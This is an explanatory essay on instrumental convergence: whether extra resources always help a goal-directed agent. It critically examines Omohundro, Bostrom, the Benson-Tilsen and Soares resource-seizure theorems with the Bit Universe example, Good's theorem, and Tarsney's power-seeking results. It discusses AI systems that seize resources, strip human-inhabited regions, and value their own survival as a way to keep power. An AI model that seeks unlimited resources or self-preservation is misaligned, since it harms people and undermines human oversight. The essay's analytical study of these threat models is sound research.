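# Do More Resources Always Help a Goal-Directed Agent? Acquisition, Decay and Failure

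## The claim that more resources never hurt

A goal-directed agent picks its actions by how well they serve some goal. People and companies qualify, and so does a chess program in a narrow sense. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued since the late 2000s that nearly any such agent will try to acquire resources once it is capable enough. Energy and computing power, for example, help with goals as different as curing cancer and making paperclips. The wider thesis, called *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones.

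The argument depends on the premise that having more resources can't leave an agent worse off, since it can always ignore the surplus. This is true under the right conditions, but the premise is only about having resources, and people use it to draw conclusions about how much an agent will try to acquire.

### A traveller with some cash

Suppose a woman's sister is getting married in another city. Being at the wedding is her *final goal*, something she values for its own sake. Catching the nine o'clock train is an *instrumental goal*, which she cares about only because it gets her to the wedding. If she misses it, a later train still gets her there for dinner. She values the whole day at 1 and the dinner alone at 0.5.

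She can walk to the station, take a bus for 3 euros, or take a taxi for 15. Walking gives her a 40% chance of making the train, the bus 70%, and the taxi 95%. To compare the options, she calculates the *expected utility* of each by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. For walking, that is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

A *strategy* is a full plan of what to do at each step (papers on reinforcement learning call it a policy). A *resource* is anything an agent can hold and use to make actions available or more effective, which here means cash and elsewhere might mean energy, tools or computing power. The *feasible set* contains every strategy the agent could carry out with what it has. If we assume that the traveller has no other use for money that day, her cash matters only through the feasible set:

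| Cash in hand | Feasible set | Best expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 euros | walk | 0.70 |
| 3 euros up to just under 15 | walk, bus | 0.85 |
| 15 euros or more | walk, bus, taxi | 0.975 |

### From "usually" to "never"

The argument about AI and resources goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

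Omohundro presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives his reason for the resource drive. For almost all goals, he said, having more space, time, free energy and matter lets a system pursue the goal better, and the system has no particular prior concern about whom it hurts in getting them. He modelled such systems as maximizers of expected utility because, he explained, an agent that behaves in any other way can be exploited, meaning that it can lose resources without getting anything it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving around the three cities and waste fuel.

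*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gave a fuller version of the claim. In its example, a robot built only to win chess games needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro added that agents will prefer to acquire resources early, because they can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. However, his general claim was only that more resources "usually" allow better outcomes.

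The same text also describes Omohundro's resource balance principle, a rule for dividing up resources. The *marginal value* of a resource is what one more unit of it adds, and an agent should shift resources between its parts until the marginal value is equal in every part. He applies the rule to memory, hardware and computation. It also seems to apply to the choice between gathering resources and using them. A chess robot that spends every hour raising money never plays a game, so at some point an hour of chess must be worth more to it than another hour of fundraising.

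The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but no drive to do it.

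Bostrom calls it entirely unwarranted to suppose that a superintelligence with no rivals would stop at some modest level of resources, such as enough hardware to run its own mind. One might expect it to stop there because much human accumulation is about status, but he gives two reasons why it might not. First, with mature technology an agent can turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computation, backup systems and defences, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Second, acquiring more resources will take far less effort than it does now. An agent needs to build only one self-replicating spacecraft (a von Neumann probe) to colonize a large part of the observable universe. Expansion could therefore be worthwhile even for an agent that cares only about its home planet, since it could use the surplus to compute better plans for the planet and to guard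 it.

Bostrom argues that discounting the future need not stop an agent from acquiring distant resources. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the agent gives to the next period relative to the present one. Discounting is exponential, while the speed of light limits the agent's holdings to polynomial growth, so the present value of far-off resources shrinks towards zero. But the present value of what the agent must spend to get them shrinks too. Suppose a probe launched at time t uses resources worth c and yields a gain g after d further periods. The agent compares γ^t × c with γ^(t+d) × g. Both contain γ^t, so the launch is worthwhile whenever γ^d × g exceeds c, regardless of the launch date. This works as long as d stays roughly constant. If the gains have to travel home from ever greater distances, d keeps growing and the agent eventually stops, which seems to be a problem for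 Bostrom's own example of an agent that cares only about one planet.

Bostrom concludes that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligence without rivals to "unlimited resource acquisition", but he qualifies this conclusion. Agents that can't easily get resources or turn them into something useful may often find the effort not worthwhile. A latecomer may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach. He adds that when an agent is unsure whether it has powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate the analysis in ways nobody yet fully understands.

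*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) strengthens the earlier claim that more resources usually help to the claim that they never hurt. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a mathematical model of an agent that gains and spends resources across the regions of a universe. They introduce their results with a short informal argument: "resources can only lead to more freedom of action, they are never detrimental". They add that resources have positive value if the best strategy the agent could hope for includes an action that requires them. On this argument, an agent will take any action that enlarges its pool of resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to.

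Bostrom had earlier said nearly the same thing about information, which is also a resource under the definition above. He notes that in formal models, the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best decision made with it minus that of the best decision made without it, and this difference is never negative. But he adds that these models rest on idealizations that often fail, such as the assumptions that the agent does not care about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake and that other agents cannot see into its mind.

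### Four claims

It is easy to slide from "never detrimental" to "will seize everything". There are at least four claims along the way, where an agent's *prospects* are the best expected utility it can attain:

1. **Never hurts.** Extra resources never lower an agent's prospects.
2. **Sometimes helps.** Extra resources raise them in some cases.
3. **Always helps.** One more unit raises them, however much the agent already has.
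4. **No limit.** Agents will therefore go on acquiring without end.

In the traveller's table, the best expected utility only rises from one row to the next, so extra resources never hurt her. If she lived next door to the station, she would be certain to catch the train on foot. Extra cash would then neither hurt nor help, because she could not improve on a certainty. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. A new supply of energy would also neither hurt nor help this AI, if it could leave the supply untouched.

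Back in her old house, the third euro raises her chance of seeing the ceremony from 0.70 to 0.85 because it buys the bus ride. The fourth through fourteenth euros add nothing. The fifteenth helps because it pays for the taxi, but no amount beyond that improves her chances. More resources therefore help her sometimes, but not always. Many goals are like this, with a few thresholds that matter and long stretches between them where extra resources make no difference.

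Bostrom gives a good example of a goal for which more resources always help. An agent that wants to make 32 paperclips, and has made them, can still use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check removes a little more doubt. Bostrom says that such an agent could pursue unlimited acquisition "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so", and his conclusion depends heavily on that condition.

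Suppose an agent starts with an 8% chance that something is wrong, each unit of energy powers one check, and each check halves the remaining chance of error. The first unit is then worth 0.04 in expected utility, the second 0.02, the third 0.01 and the fourth 0.005. Every further unit still helps a little. But if gathering a unit lowers expected utility by 0.0075, the agent gathers three and stops. If that loss were ten times smaller, it would stop at six, and if it were a hundred times smaller, it would still stop at ten, because the benefit falls so steeply. The agent goes on forever only if the loss is zero or keeps shrinking as fast as the benefit does. Bostrom thinks the process might continue indefinitely because he expects resources to keep getting easier to acquire, but that is a forecast about technology and does not follow from the value of resources alone.

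The last two claims also differ in kind. The claim that resources never hurt, or that they always help, is a comparison between an agent with more and the same agent with less, assuming the extra took no effort or risk to get. The claim that an agent will acquire without limit is a prediction about what it does when getting more takes time or energy, or carries risk. There are also doubts about how many goals favour acquisition at all. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test whether a wide range of ends have common means.

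### How much an agent would take

The difference between these claims matters for AI because the feared conflict with humans is over how much an AI system would take. If resources merely never hurt, the system has no reason yet to take any. If they help up to some threshold, it takes what it needs, which may be a data centre and a power contract. Even that could harm people if it came from something they depend on. Only an agent for which more resources are always worth what it takes to get them has a lasting reason to take the rest, which could include people, since Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources".

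The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will simply leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that even if sunlight is easier to harvest in the asteroid belt, an agent indifferent to what happens on Earth will strip Earth as well, unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. They think the yield is high, because each square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds about ten times that amount in plants and other biomass. This answers Tipler if the agent still has a use for more energy after harvesting the asteroids. It doesn't work for an agent with the traveller's kind of goal, whose needs the asteroids have already met, because Earth's energy would be worth nothing to that agent and any resources used to harvest it would be a net loss.

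These arguments all assume that a resource stays intact until the agent wants it. The traveller's banknotes do last from breakfast to nine o'clock, and in the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model, whatever the agent leaves unused carries over intact to the next step. Most physical resources are less durable. Food spoils, batteries lose charge, machines break unless somebody services them, and a hard drive can fail at random. Omohundro does discuss damage, but as a reason to hold more, since he expects systems to store redundant copies of their data in several places. He argues for acquiring resources early because the agent can then use them for longer, which assumes that they last. And if a resource needs upkeep, or does damage when it breaks, a surplus may leave the agent worse off even if the agent ignores it.

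## Why a larger set of options cannot lower the best attainable value

Economists use the term *free disposal* for the ability to ignore or discard a resource without any loss. Given free disposal and four other conditions, the claim that extra resources never hurt an agent is a theorem with a very short proof.

### The inequality

Let F₁ be an agent's feasible set before it gets some resource, F₂ its feasible set afterwards, and V(s) the expected utility of a strategy s. Suppose that every strategy in F₁ is also in F₂ and has the same value there. Then:

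max V(s) over F₂ ≥ max V(s) over F₁

The best strategy in F₁ is still available in F₂, so the best strategy in F₂ is at least as good. If there are infinitely many strategies, there may be no best one. The same argument then works with the supremum, the smallest number that no strategy's value exceeds, in place of the maximum.

The best value in the larger set can equal the best value in the smaller one. With 15 euros, the traveller's best option is the taxi, at 0.975. Suppose that with 40 euros she could also hire a limousine, which is slower in narrow streets and gives her a 90% chance of making the train. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Her cash has more than doubled and she has a fourth option, but her best expected utility is still 0.975.

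Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, derive the same inequality while discussing why an AI system could seek resources without being hostile. They call it a limited result for a "pure expansion of options" and note that the inequality need not be strict. They also warn that more resources do not always improve outcomes, since a resource may be irrelevant or expensive, or may bring constraints and risks.

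### The five conditions

Free disposal means that the traveller can leave her extra 25 euros in her purse. If the money came as a sack of copper coins that she had to carry, she could no longer walk to the station as fast as before, so she would lose an option she used to have.

The old options must also stay available at their old value. A bus company might give free passes to people with low incomes and withdraw them when a passenger's income rises. If the company bases eligibility on last month's income, the passenger can't get her pass back by giving the extra money away, so free disposal alone does not ensure that she keeps her old options.

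Acquisition must involve no loss of utility, because the inequality leaves out whatever the agent gave up to get the resource. If the resource raises the best attainable value from V₁ to V₂ and getting it lowers expected utility by c, the agent gains only if V₂ − V₁ is greater than c. Moving from the bus to the taxi is worth 0.125 to the traveller, so she would accept any smaller loss to get the fare. Access to the limousine is worth nothing to her, so any effort to get it leaves her worse off.

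The argument requires the environment to stay the same. Sienicki and Sienicki note that acquiring something may change the surroundings, take time or provoke responses, and that an honest evaluation has to include these effects. For example, a full purse may attract a pickpocket.

Finally, the agent must pick the best option. Suppose a traveller with bus fare tosses a coin to choose between walking, worth 0.70, and the bus, worth 0.85. Her expected utility is 0.775. If she also considers a tram in the wrong direction, which is certain to make her miss the train and is worth 0.5, and picks at random among the three, her expected utility falls to about 0.68, although the best option is still worth 0.85. This condition matters for AI systems because training does not guarantee that they choose well. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, the inequality does not show whether a learned policy uses its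 additional options effectively.

### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a corresponding result for information, that an agent that maximizes expected utility can always expect to do at least as well if it makes a free observation before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence when one based on less evidence is just as correct relative to that evidence. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

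Suppose the traveller has 3 euros and a free app that shows the traffic. The road is clear with probability 0.7, in which case the bus always makes the train, and jammed with probability 0.3, in which case the bus always misses it. Walking gives her a 40% chance either way. Each cell below is the probability of that traffic multiplied by the expected utility of the action in it:

| | Road clear | Road jammed | Total |
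|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Walk | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

Without the app she has to choose a whole row, and the better row is worth 0.85. With the app she can take the larger number in each column, which gives her 0.70 + 0.21 = 0.91. Choosing the best cell in every column can never give less than the best single row. If f(j, k) is the cell for action j and observation k, Good's theorem rests on this inequality:

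Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal only if a single action is best whatever the agent observes. If the station were too far to reach on foot in time, the bus would be at least as good as walking in any traffic, so the app would not help.

The theorem is closely related to the inequality for feasible sets, because looking at the app adds the strategy "bus if clear, walk if jammed" and keeps the strategy "bus, whatever the app shows". The theorem therefore depends on similar conditions, and philosophers have found cases where those conditions fail. In one case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, you can read a plot summary before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. If you learn who the villain is, the novel loses its suspense, which lowers the value of an option you already had.

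Another case involves two boxes and a reliable predictor who has guessed whether you will look out of the window to check for rain. If she expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. Otherwise she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think she is equally likely to have made either guess. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you will become confident that she expected it and take the black box, which by your present estimate is worth only 50 cents on average. If you judge actions only by what they cause, as causal decision theory recommends, you should not look.

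The strategy "look, then take the white box anyway" would still be worth $1 by your present estimate, so the feasible set has not lost anything of value. But you won't carry out that strategy once you have looked. An agent that expects to change its mind in this way can have reason to avoid even a free option.

The usual defence of the theorem, which Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes as Bayesian lore, is that learning has a hidden downside in every apparent exception. This works for the crime novel, where the downside is lost suspense, but it seems less convincing for the boxes. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* argues that Good's theorem may be false, and that the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is rational only when it is a way to do that. The theorem also requires precise beliefs and desires. *Can free evidence be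 bad?* shows that it doesn't carry over to imprecise ones under the existing decision theories for them.

### Two kinds of freedom of action

Benson-Tilsen and Soares supported their claim about resources by saying that resources can only lead to more "freedom of action". This phrase could refer to the number of options an agent has or to the value of the best one. Economists have studied this difference at length. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) survey ways to rank sets of options. One way is to rank each set by its best option, which they call the indirect-utility criterion.

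The alternative is to count. Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (online edition 2016), showed that three plausible axioms leave no other way to rank finite sets by freedom of choice:

1. Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

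All one-option sets tie under the first axiom, and applying the third repeatedly extends the tie to any two sets of equal size. The second axiom then ranks the larger set higher whenever the sizes differ.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting options naive. Barberà and colleagues report an objection from the economist Amartya Sen, who compares being allowed only to walk home with being allowed only to hop home on one leg. Both cases offer one option, but Sen finds it absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom when he must hop.

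Jones and Robert Sugden tried to count only options that some reasonable person would prefer to all the others. Barberà and colleagues show why this conflicts with the first axiom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to a set that contains only hopping then increases freedom, but adding hopping to a set that contains only walking doesn't. The set with both options therefore offers more freedom than hopping alone and the same freedom as walking alone, so walking alone must offer more freedom than hopping alone. Under the first axiom, the two must offer equal freedom.

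Suppose a hundred more taxis pull up outside the traveller's house, each with between a 94.9% and a 95.1% chance of getting her to the train on time. If she has the fare, her options increase from 3 to 103, but her best expected utility increases only from 0.975 to at most 0.9755. Measured by the number of options, she has about 34 times as much freedom of action as before, but she gains almost nothing unless she needs a spare taxi.

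Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this point against Alexander Turner and colleagues' theorem that most goals favour keeping more options open. Thorstad imagines an AI agent that can enter Dreamland, a large network of states that it can move between but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there rather than stay in the ordinary world. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would notice that the states are much alike and value them similarly, in which case we can learn little about what it will do by counting them.

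Barberà and colleagues note that someone who doesn't know what they will want later still has good reason to prefer a larger set of options, because it might contain whatever they turn out to want. An observer trying to predict an AI system without knowing its goals faces a similar problem.

### Power when nobody knows the goals

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks when a larger set of options is better for most possible goals. He uses decision trees, which contain points where the agent chooses, points where chance decides with fixed probabilities, and a finite number of final outcomes (at least three). Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, which is a probability for each final outcome. The agent may randomize between strategies. At every choice, it moves to the position that offers the lottery with the highest expected utility.

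Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. He requires only that the draw treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utility functions, and almost never produce an agent that values every outcome equally. He then distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. A ranking of positions is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher with probability 1.

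Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and he makes this precise in four ways:

| Power relation | What the stronger position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the weaker position's lotteries, and more | Strict, not absolute |
| Interiority | All of them, with room to move in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | All of them and more, after swapping outcomes | Weak only |
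| Permuted interiority | All of them with room in every direction, after swapping outcomes | Strict, not absolute |

Suppose an agent's current position gives it outcomes A, B and C with a one-third chance each. A second position offers the same lottery and also lets the agent have A for certain, so it has more power by inclusion. Agents that value A above the average of the three will choose the second position, and the others will be indifferent and flip a coin. If the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, half of all agents are in each group, so 75% choose the larger set. No agent has a reason to prefer the smaller one. In general, any lottery outside the smaller set is better than everything inside it under some range of utility functions, and a randomly drawn utility function has a positive probability of falling in that range.

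Interiority is a stronger condition, which holds if a third position lets the agent shift a tenth of the probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers some outcome to another can then do better. For example, an agent that values A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0 increases its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6. It would accept a risk p of ending up with C while moving to the third position, as long as (1 − p) × 0.6 is greater than 0.5, which means p is below one sixth.

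This willingness to pay is part of Tarsney's reply to Gallow, who had objected that some definitions of power make it trivial that power is useful. Tarsney also replies that inclusion and interiority cover several goals that people have called convergent. For example, a destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power. Tarsney treats free information the same way and relates it to Good's theorem.

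He is more cautious about resources. Money, energy or computing power would give an agent more power by interiority if they made it better at pursuing any end, but he concedes that this assumption involves "quite a bit of idealization". The requirement is very strong, because an agent that can already rule out some outcome has a lottery at the edge of what is possible, and no larger set can have room around that lottery in every direction. The traveller can make sure of missing the wedding by staying at home, so no amount of money would give her more power in this sense. Money can still add to the lotteries available to her, but inclusion only supports the claims that extra resources never hurt and sometimes help. The claim that they always help would need something like interiority.

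The permuted relations drop the requirement that the stronger position offers the same outcomes. This allows more comparisons, but the results are weaker. In Tarsney's example, one position gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping A and B turns the first position's only lottery into one of the two in the second, so the second has more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers A to B will choose the first position and an agent that prefers B to A will choose the second. Both preferences are equally likely, so the extra option does not make the second position more likely to be chosen. Permuted interiority does make the stronger position more likely to be chosen, because an agent that is nearly indifferent between the positions will take the one with more room.

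Tarsney then proves that no ranking of all possible positions is even weakly convergent. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one of them and get the other three with equal probability. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and get the rest with 1/6 each. An agent that finds one outcome terrible (0) and the others fine (1) gets an expected value of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. So a random agent's more likely choice depends on which kind of agent is more common, and Tarsney's assumptions about how agents are drawn don't determine that.

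Tarsney expects real choices to fall into this gap often, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Buying a machine uses up money, so the owner can no longer do everything that the money allowed. No expected-utility maximizer can do better than absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence will predict more about AI agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they may want. He does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

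An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. If they want different toppings and refuse to give way, each can get their own choice only if the others cannot block it. Tarsney leaves open when agents in such conflicts will have reason to disempower each other.

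## The Benson-Tilsen and Soares model of resource seizure

Benson-Tilsen and Soares based their reply to Tipler on a model of when an agent would leave part of the world alone, and concluded that it rarely would. According to *New paper* (2015), the announcement of the result by their institute, MIRI, highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are useful enough to justify extracting them.

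Thorstad notes that most other theorems about power-seeking AI build on Turner and colleagues' model, in which an agent moves between states and has no separate stock of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give their agent such a stock, so their model is better suited to studying what happens when resources decay.

### Regions and a pool of resources

The universe consists of n regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action aᵢ for each region i, and the region's next state depends only on that action and the region's present state sᵢ. Regions therefore affect each other only through the agent's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this is not entirely realistic, because real physics has no built-in boundaries between regions. They need the boundaries to describe an agent that cares about some regions and not others.

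At step t the agent holds a pool of resources Rᵗ. It divides some or all of the pool among the regions, and no item can go to two regions at once. The share Rᵢᵗ allocated to region i determines which actions the agent can take there. Doing nothing requires no resources. The pool can contain technology as well as energy and matter. For example, the agent might be able to turn ore into steel in a region only if it allocates a furnace there.

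Let Gᵢ(Rᵢᵗ, aᵢᵗ, sᵢᵗ) be the set of resources that the agent gets back from region i after the step. This may be more than it put in, or less, or something different. The pool at the next step is then:

Rᵗ⁺¹ = (Rᵗ − ⋃ᵢ Rᵢᵗ) ∪ ⋃ᵢ Gᵢ(Rᵢᵗ, aᵢᵗ, sᵢᵗ)

The bracket contains everything the agent left unallocated, and the rest of the formula adds what comes back from the regions.

A strategy in this model specifies every action and every allocation until the agent halts. The agent's utility depends only on the final state s and is a sum over regions, U(s) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(sᵢ). The agent picks a feasible strategy that maximizes this utility. It does not discount the future, and it values resources only for what it can do with them.

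Suppose an agent with a saw has access to a workshop and a forest. It values a finished table in the workshop at 1 and an empty workshop at 0, and it needs one plank to build the table. It doesn't care what happens to the forest.

Having a second saw can never hurt this agent, because the model builds in four of the five conditions behind the inequality for feasible sets. But the model does not guarantee that the agent can get the saw without giving something up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares address this with their definition of a "cheap lunch".

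### Cheap lunches

The theorems use four definitions:

- A *null action* yields no new resources, so Gᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) ⊆ Rᵢ. Doing nothing is a null action, and so is using up whatever went in.
- An agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ has the same value in every state of the region.
- A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action returns all the resources it uses, so Gᵢ ⊇ Rᵢ, and at least one action yields something new.
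- A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources.

In this model, a cheap lunch is a plan that gives the agent back the resources it used, plus more. For example, the agent takes a saw into the forest, cuts a plank, and comes back with both. A free lunch is a plan that needs no resources to start with, such as picking up a fallen branch by hand.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to produce and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter, since each action must return its inputs by the next step. A solar panel therefore qualifies only if a single step is long enough to build the panel and recover the energy used.

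A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy does not need in other regions at the time. For example, an agent that needs its saw in the workshop all day can't also use the saw to cut planks in the forest.

*Lemma 1.* Let b be a feasible strategy that takes only null actions in region i, and let a be a compatible cheap lunch there. Let c be the strategy that follows a in region i and b everywhere else. Then c is feasible, and if the agent is indifferent to region i, U(c) = U(b).

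To prove this, Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare the resource pools under b and c one step at a time. Both strategies start with the same pool. Region i never adds anything to the pool under b, while under c it returns everything that went in and sometimes more. The pool under c therefore always contains the whole pool under b, so the agent can still do everything that b requires in the other regions. Those regions end in the same states as under b, and the agent does not care how region i ends.

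*Theorem 1.* If an optimal strategy is compatible with a cheap lunch in region i, and the agent is indifferent to that region, then some optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

In the proof, if the original strategy has no such action, Lemma 1 lets the agent add the cheap lunch without losing utility. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so the result then holds whatever the agent values elsewhere.

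Theorem 1 corresponds to the claim that resources never hurt. If there is already a table in the workshop, the agent neither gains nor loses by cutting a plank, so cutting it and leaving the forest alone are both optimal. The theorem doesn't determine which the agent will choose. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take the theorem to mean that interference is hard to rule out, because you would have to check that no plan for the region is a cheap lunch compatible with an optimal strategy.

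*Theorem 2.* Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without new resources from region i. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, some strategy b for the other regions has U(b) > u, and a compatible cheap lunch in region i supplies the extra resources b needs. Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

Let uᵢ be the constant value of region i. The agent gets U(b) + uᵢ by combining b with the cheap lunch. Any strategy with only null actions in region i gives the agent at most u + uᵢ, which is less, so no such strategy is optimal. In the example, u is 0 and U(b) is 1, so the agent goes into the forest for a plank.

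*Theorem 3.* Let Δuᵢ be the difference in value between the best and worst states of region i. If U(b) > u + Δuᵢ and the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i, even if the agent cares about the region.

Even if the cheap lunch leaves region i in its worst state, the proof shows that the total is higher than u plus the value of the region's best state. An agent that values an untouched forest 0.3 more than one with a felled tree still cuts the plank, because the table it makes from the plank is worth 1. If the difference is 1.5, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent leaves the tree standing.

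Theorems 2 and 3 guarantee only that the agent takes at least one non-null action. An agent that cuts one plank and leaves the rest of the forest standing satisfies both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that rational agents will tend to "seize all available resources", but this much stronger claim doesn't follow from these theorems alone.

A non-null action can also be a trade, such as buying a plank from people who live in the forest and sell timber. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this, and their model predicts that agents will trade and cooperate as long as that brings in more than taking resources by force. Mark Waser had argued that cooperation is a convergent instrumental goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this holds only while trade is the easiest way to get resources from people. They consider that assumption reasonable only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity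 as a whole.

### The Bit Universe

The case for wholesale stripping comes from a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region contains m bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X (disordered). At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy in a region to flip one bit there between 0 and 1. Each region has a weight wᵢ of at least 0. The agent's utility is the number of 1s in each region times that region's weight, summed over all regions.

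This example has two regions with three bits each. People live in region h, which starts as 0 0 1. Region g starts as 0 0 0 and has a weight of 3. The agent starts with no energy.

Suppose the weight of h is 0. If the agent leaves h alone, it can burn one bit in g and use the energy to set another to 1. It could burn the third bit too, but there would be nothing left to set, so it ends with a utility of 3. Burning bits in h instead is a free lunch. The agent burns one bit there in the first step, then in the second burns another and uses the first unit of energy to set a bit in g to 1. After four steps, h is X X X, g is 1 1 1 and the agent has a utility of 9.

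The outcome depends on the weight of h as follows:

| Weight of h | What the agent burns | h at the end | g at the end | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All of h | X X X | 1 1 1 | 9 |
| 1 | All of h | X X X | 1 1 1 | 9 |
| 5 | Two bits of g | 1 1 1 | X X 0 | 15 |

The agent can't end up with more than three 1s in total, so it puts them all in the region with the higher weight. At a weight of 1, the best and worst states of h differ by 3, and Theorem 3 applies because 9 is greater than 3 + 3. At a weight of 5, they differ by 15, so the condition fails. The agent then takes no energy from h, but it turns both of the 0s there into 1s.

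Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that is indifferent to region h and gives every other region a positive weight. They prove that if there are at least m 0s outside h at the start, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in h or all but one. A strategy that leaves two bits in h unburned can always be improved. If there is still a 0 outside h, the agent could burn one of the two bits to set that 0 to 1. If there isn't, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside h, because h did not supply enough energy to deal with all the 0s there. It could have burned one of the two bits in h instead and, if the bit this saved was a 0, used the other to set it to 1.

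The example depends heavily on the condition about the 0s. If g starts as 0 1 1, the agent needs only one unit of energy to complete it, so it burns one bit in h. Burning the other two would neither help nor hurt, which puts the agent in the same position as the wedding traveller once she has her taxi fare. The agent has a reason to strip the whole region only if it has enough unmet needs elsewhere to use nearly all the energy, so the example assumes the large need for energy that it seems to demonstrate.

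If the agent does care about h, its behaviour can depend on small details of the starting position. Suppose three regions have weights of 1, 2 and 3, and each contains one usable bit, set to 1, 0 and 0 respectively. The agent needs energy to set the last bit to 1. It burns the middle bit, which adds nothing to its utility because it is 0, and ends with a utility of 4. If it burned the first bit instead, it would lose 1 point and end with 3, even though that bit is in the region with the lowest weight.

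In general, an agent that gives h a positive weight leaves at most one 0 there, since it could always burn one of two remaining 0s to set the other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that h is not safe whatever the agent's values are, on the further premise that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. If the people in h want it to be 0 0 1, for example, an agent that cares little about the region turns it into X X X, and one that cares a lot turns it into 1 1 1. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects among other things that designers could give h a large weight.

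Thorstad's restatement of the Bit Universe differs from the original. He adds up utility over all time steps instead of taking it from the final state, and he treats a 0 as a spent bit, so only 1s yield energy. A region of 0 0 0 therefore yields three units of energy in the original but none in his version.

### A stock that never shrinks

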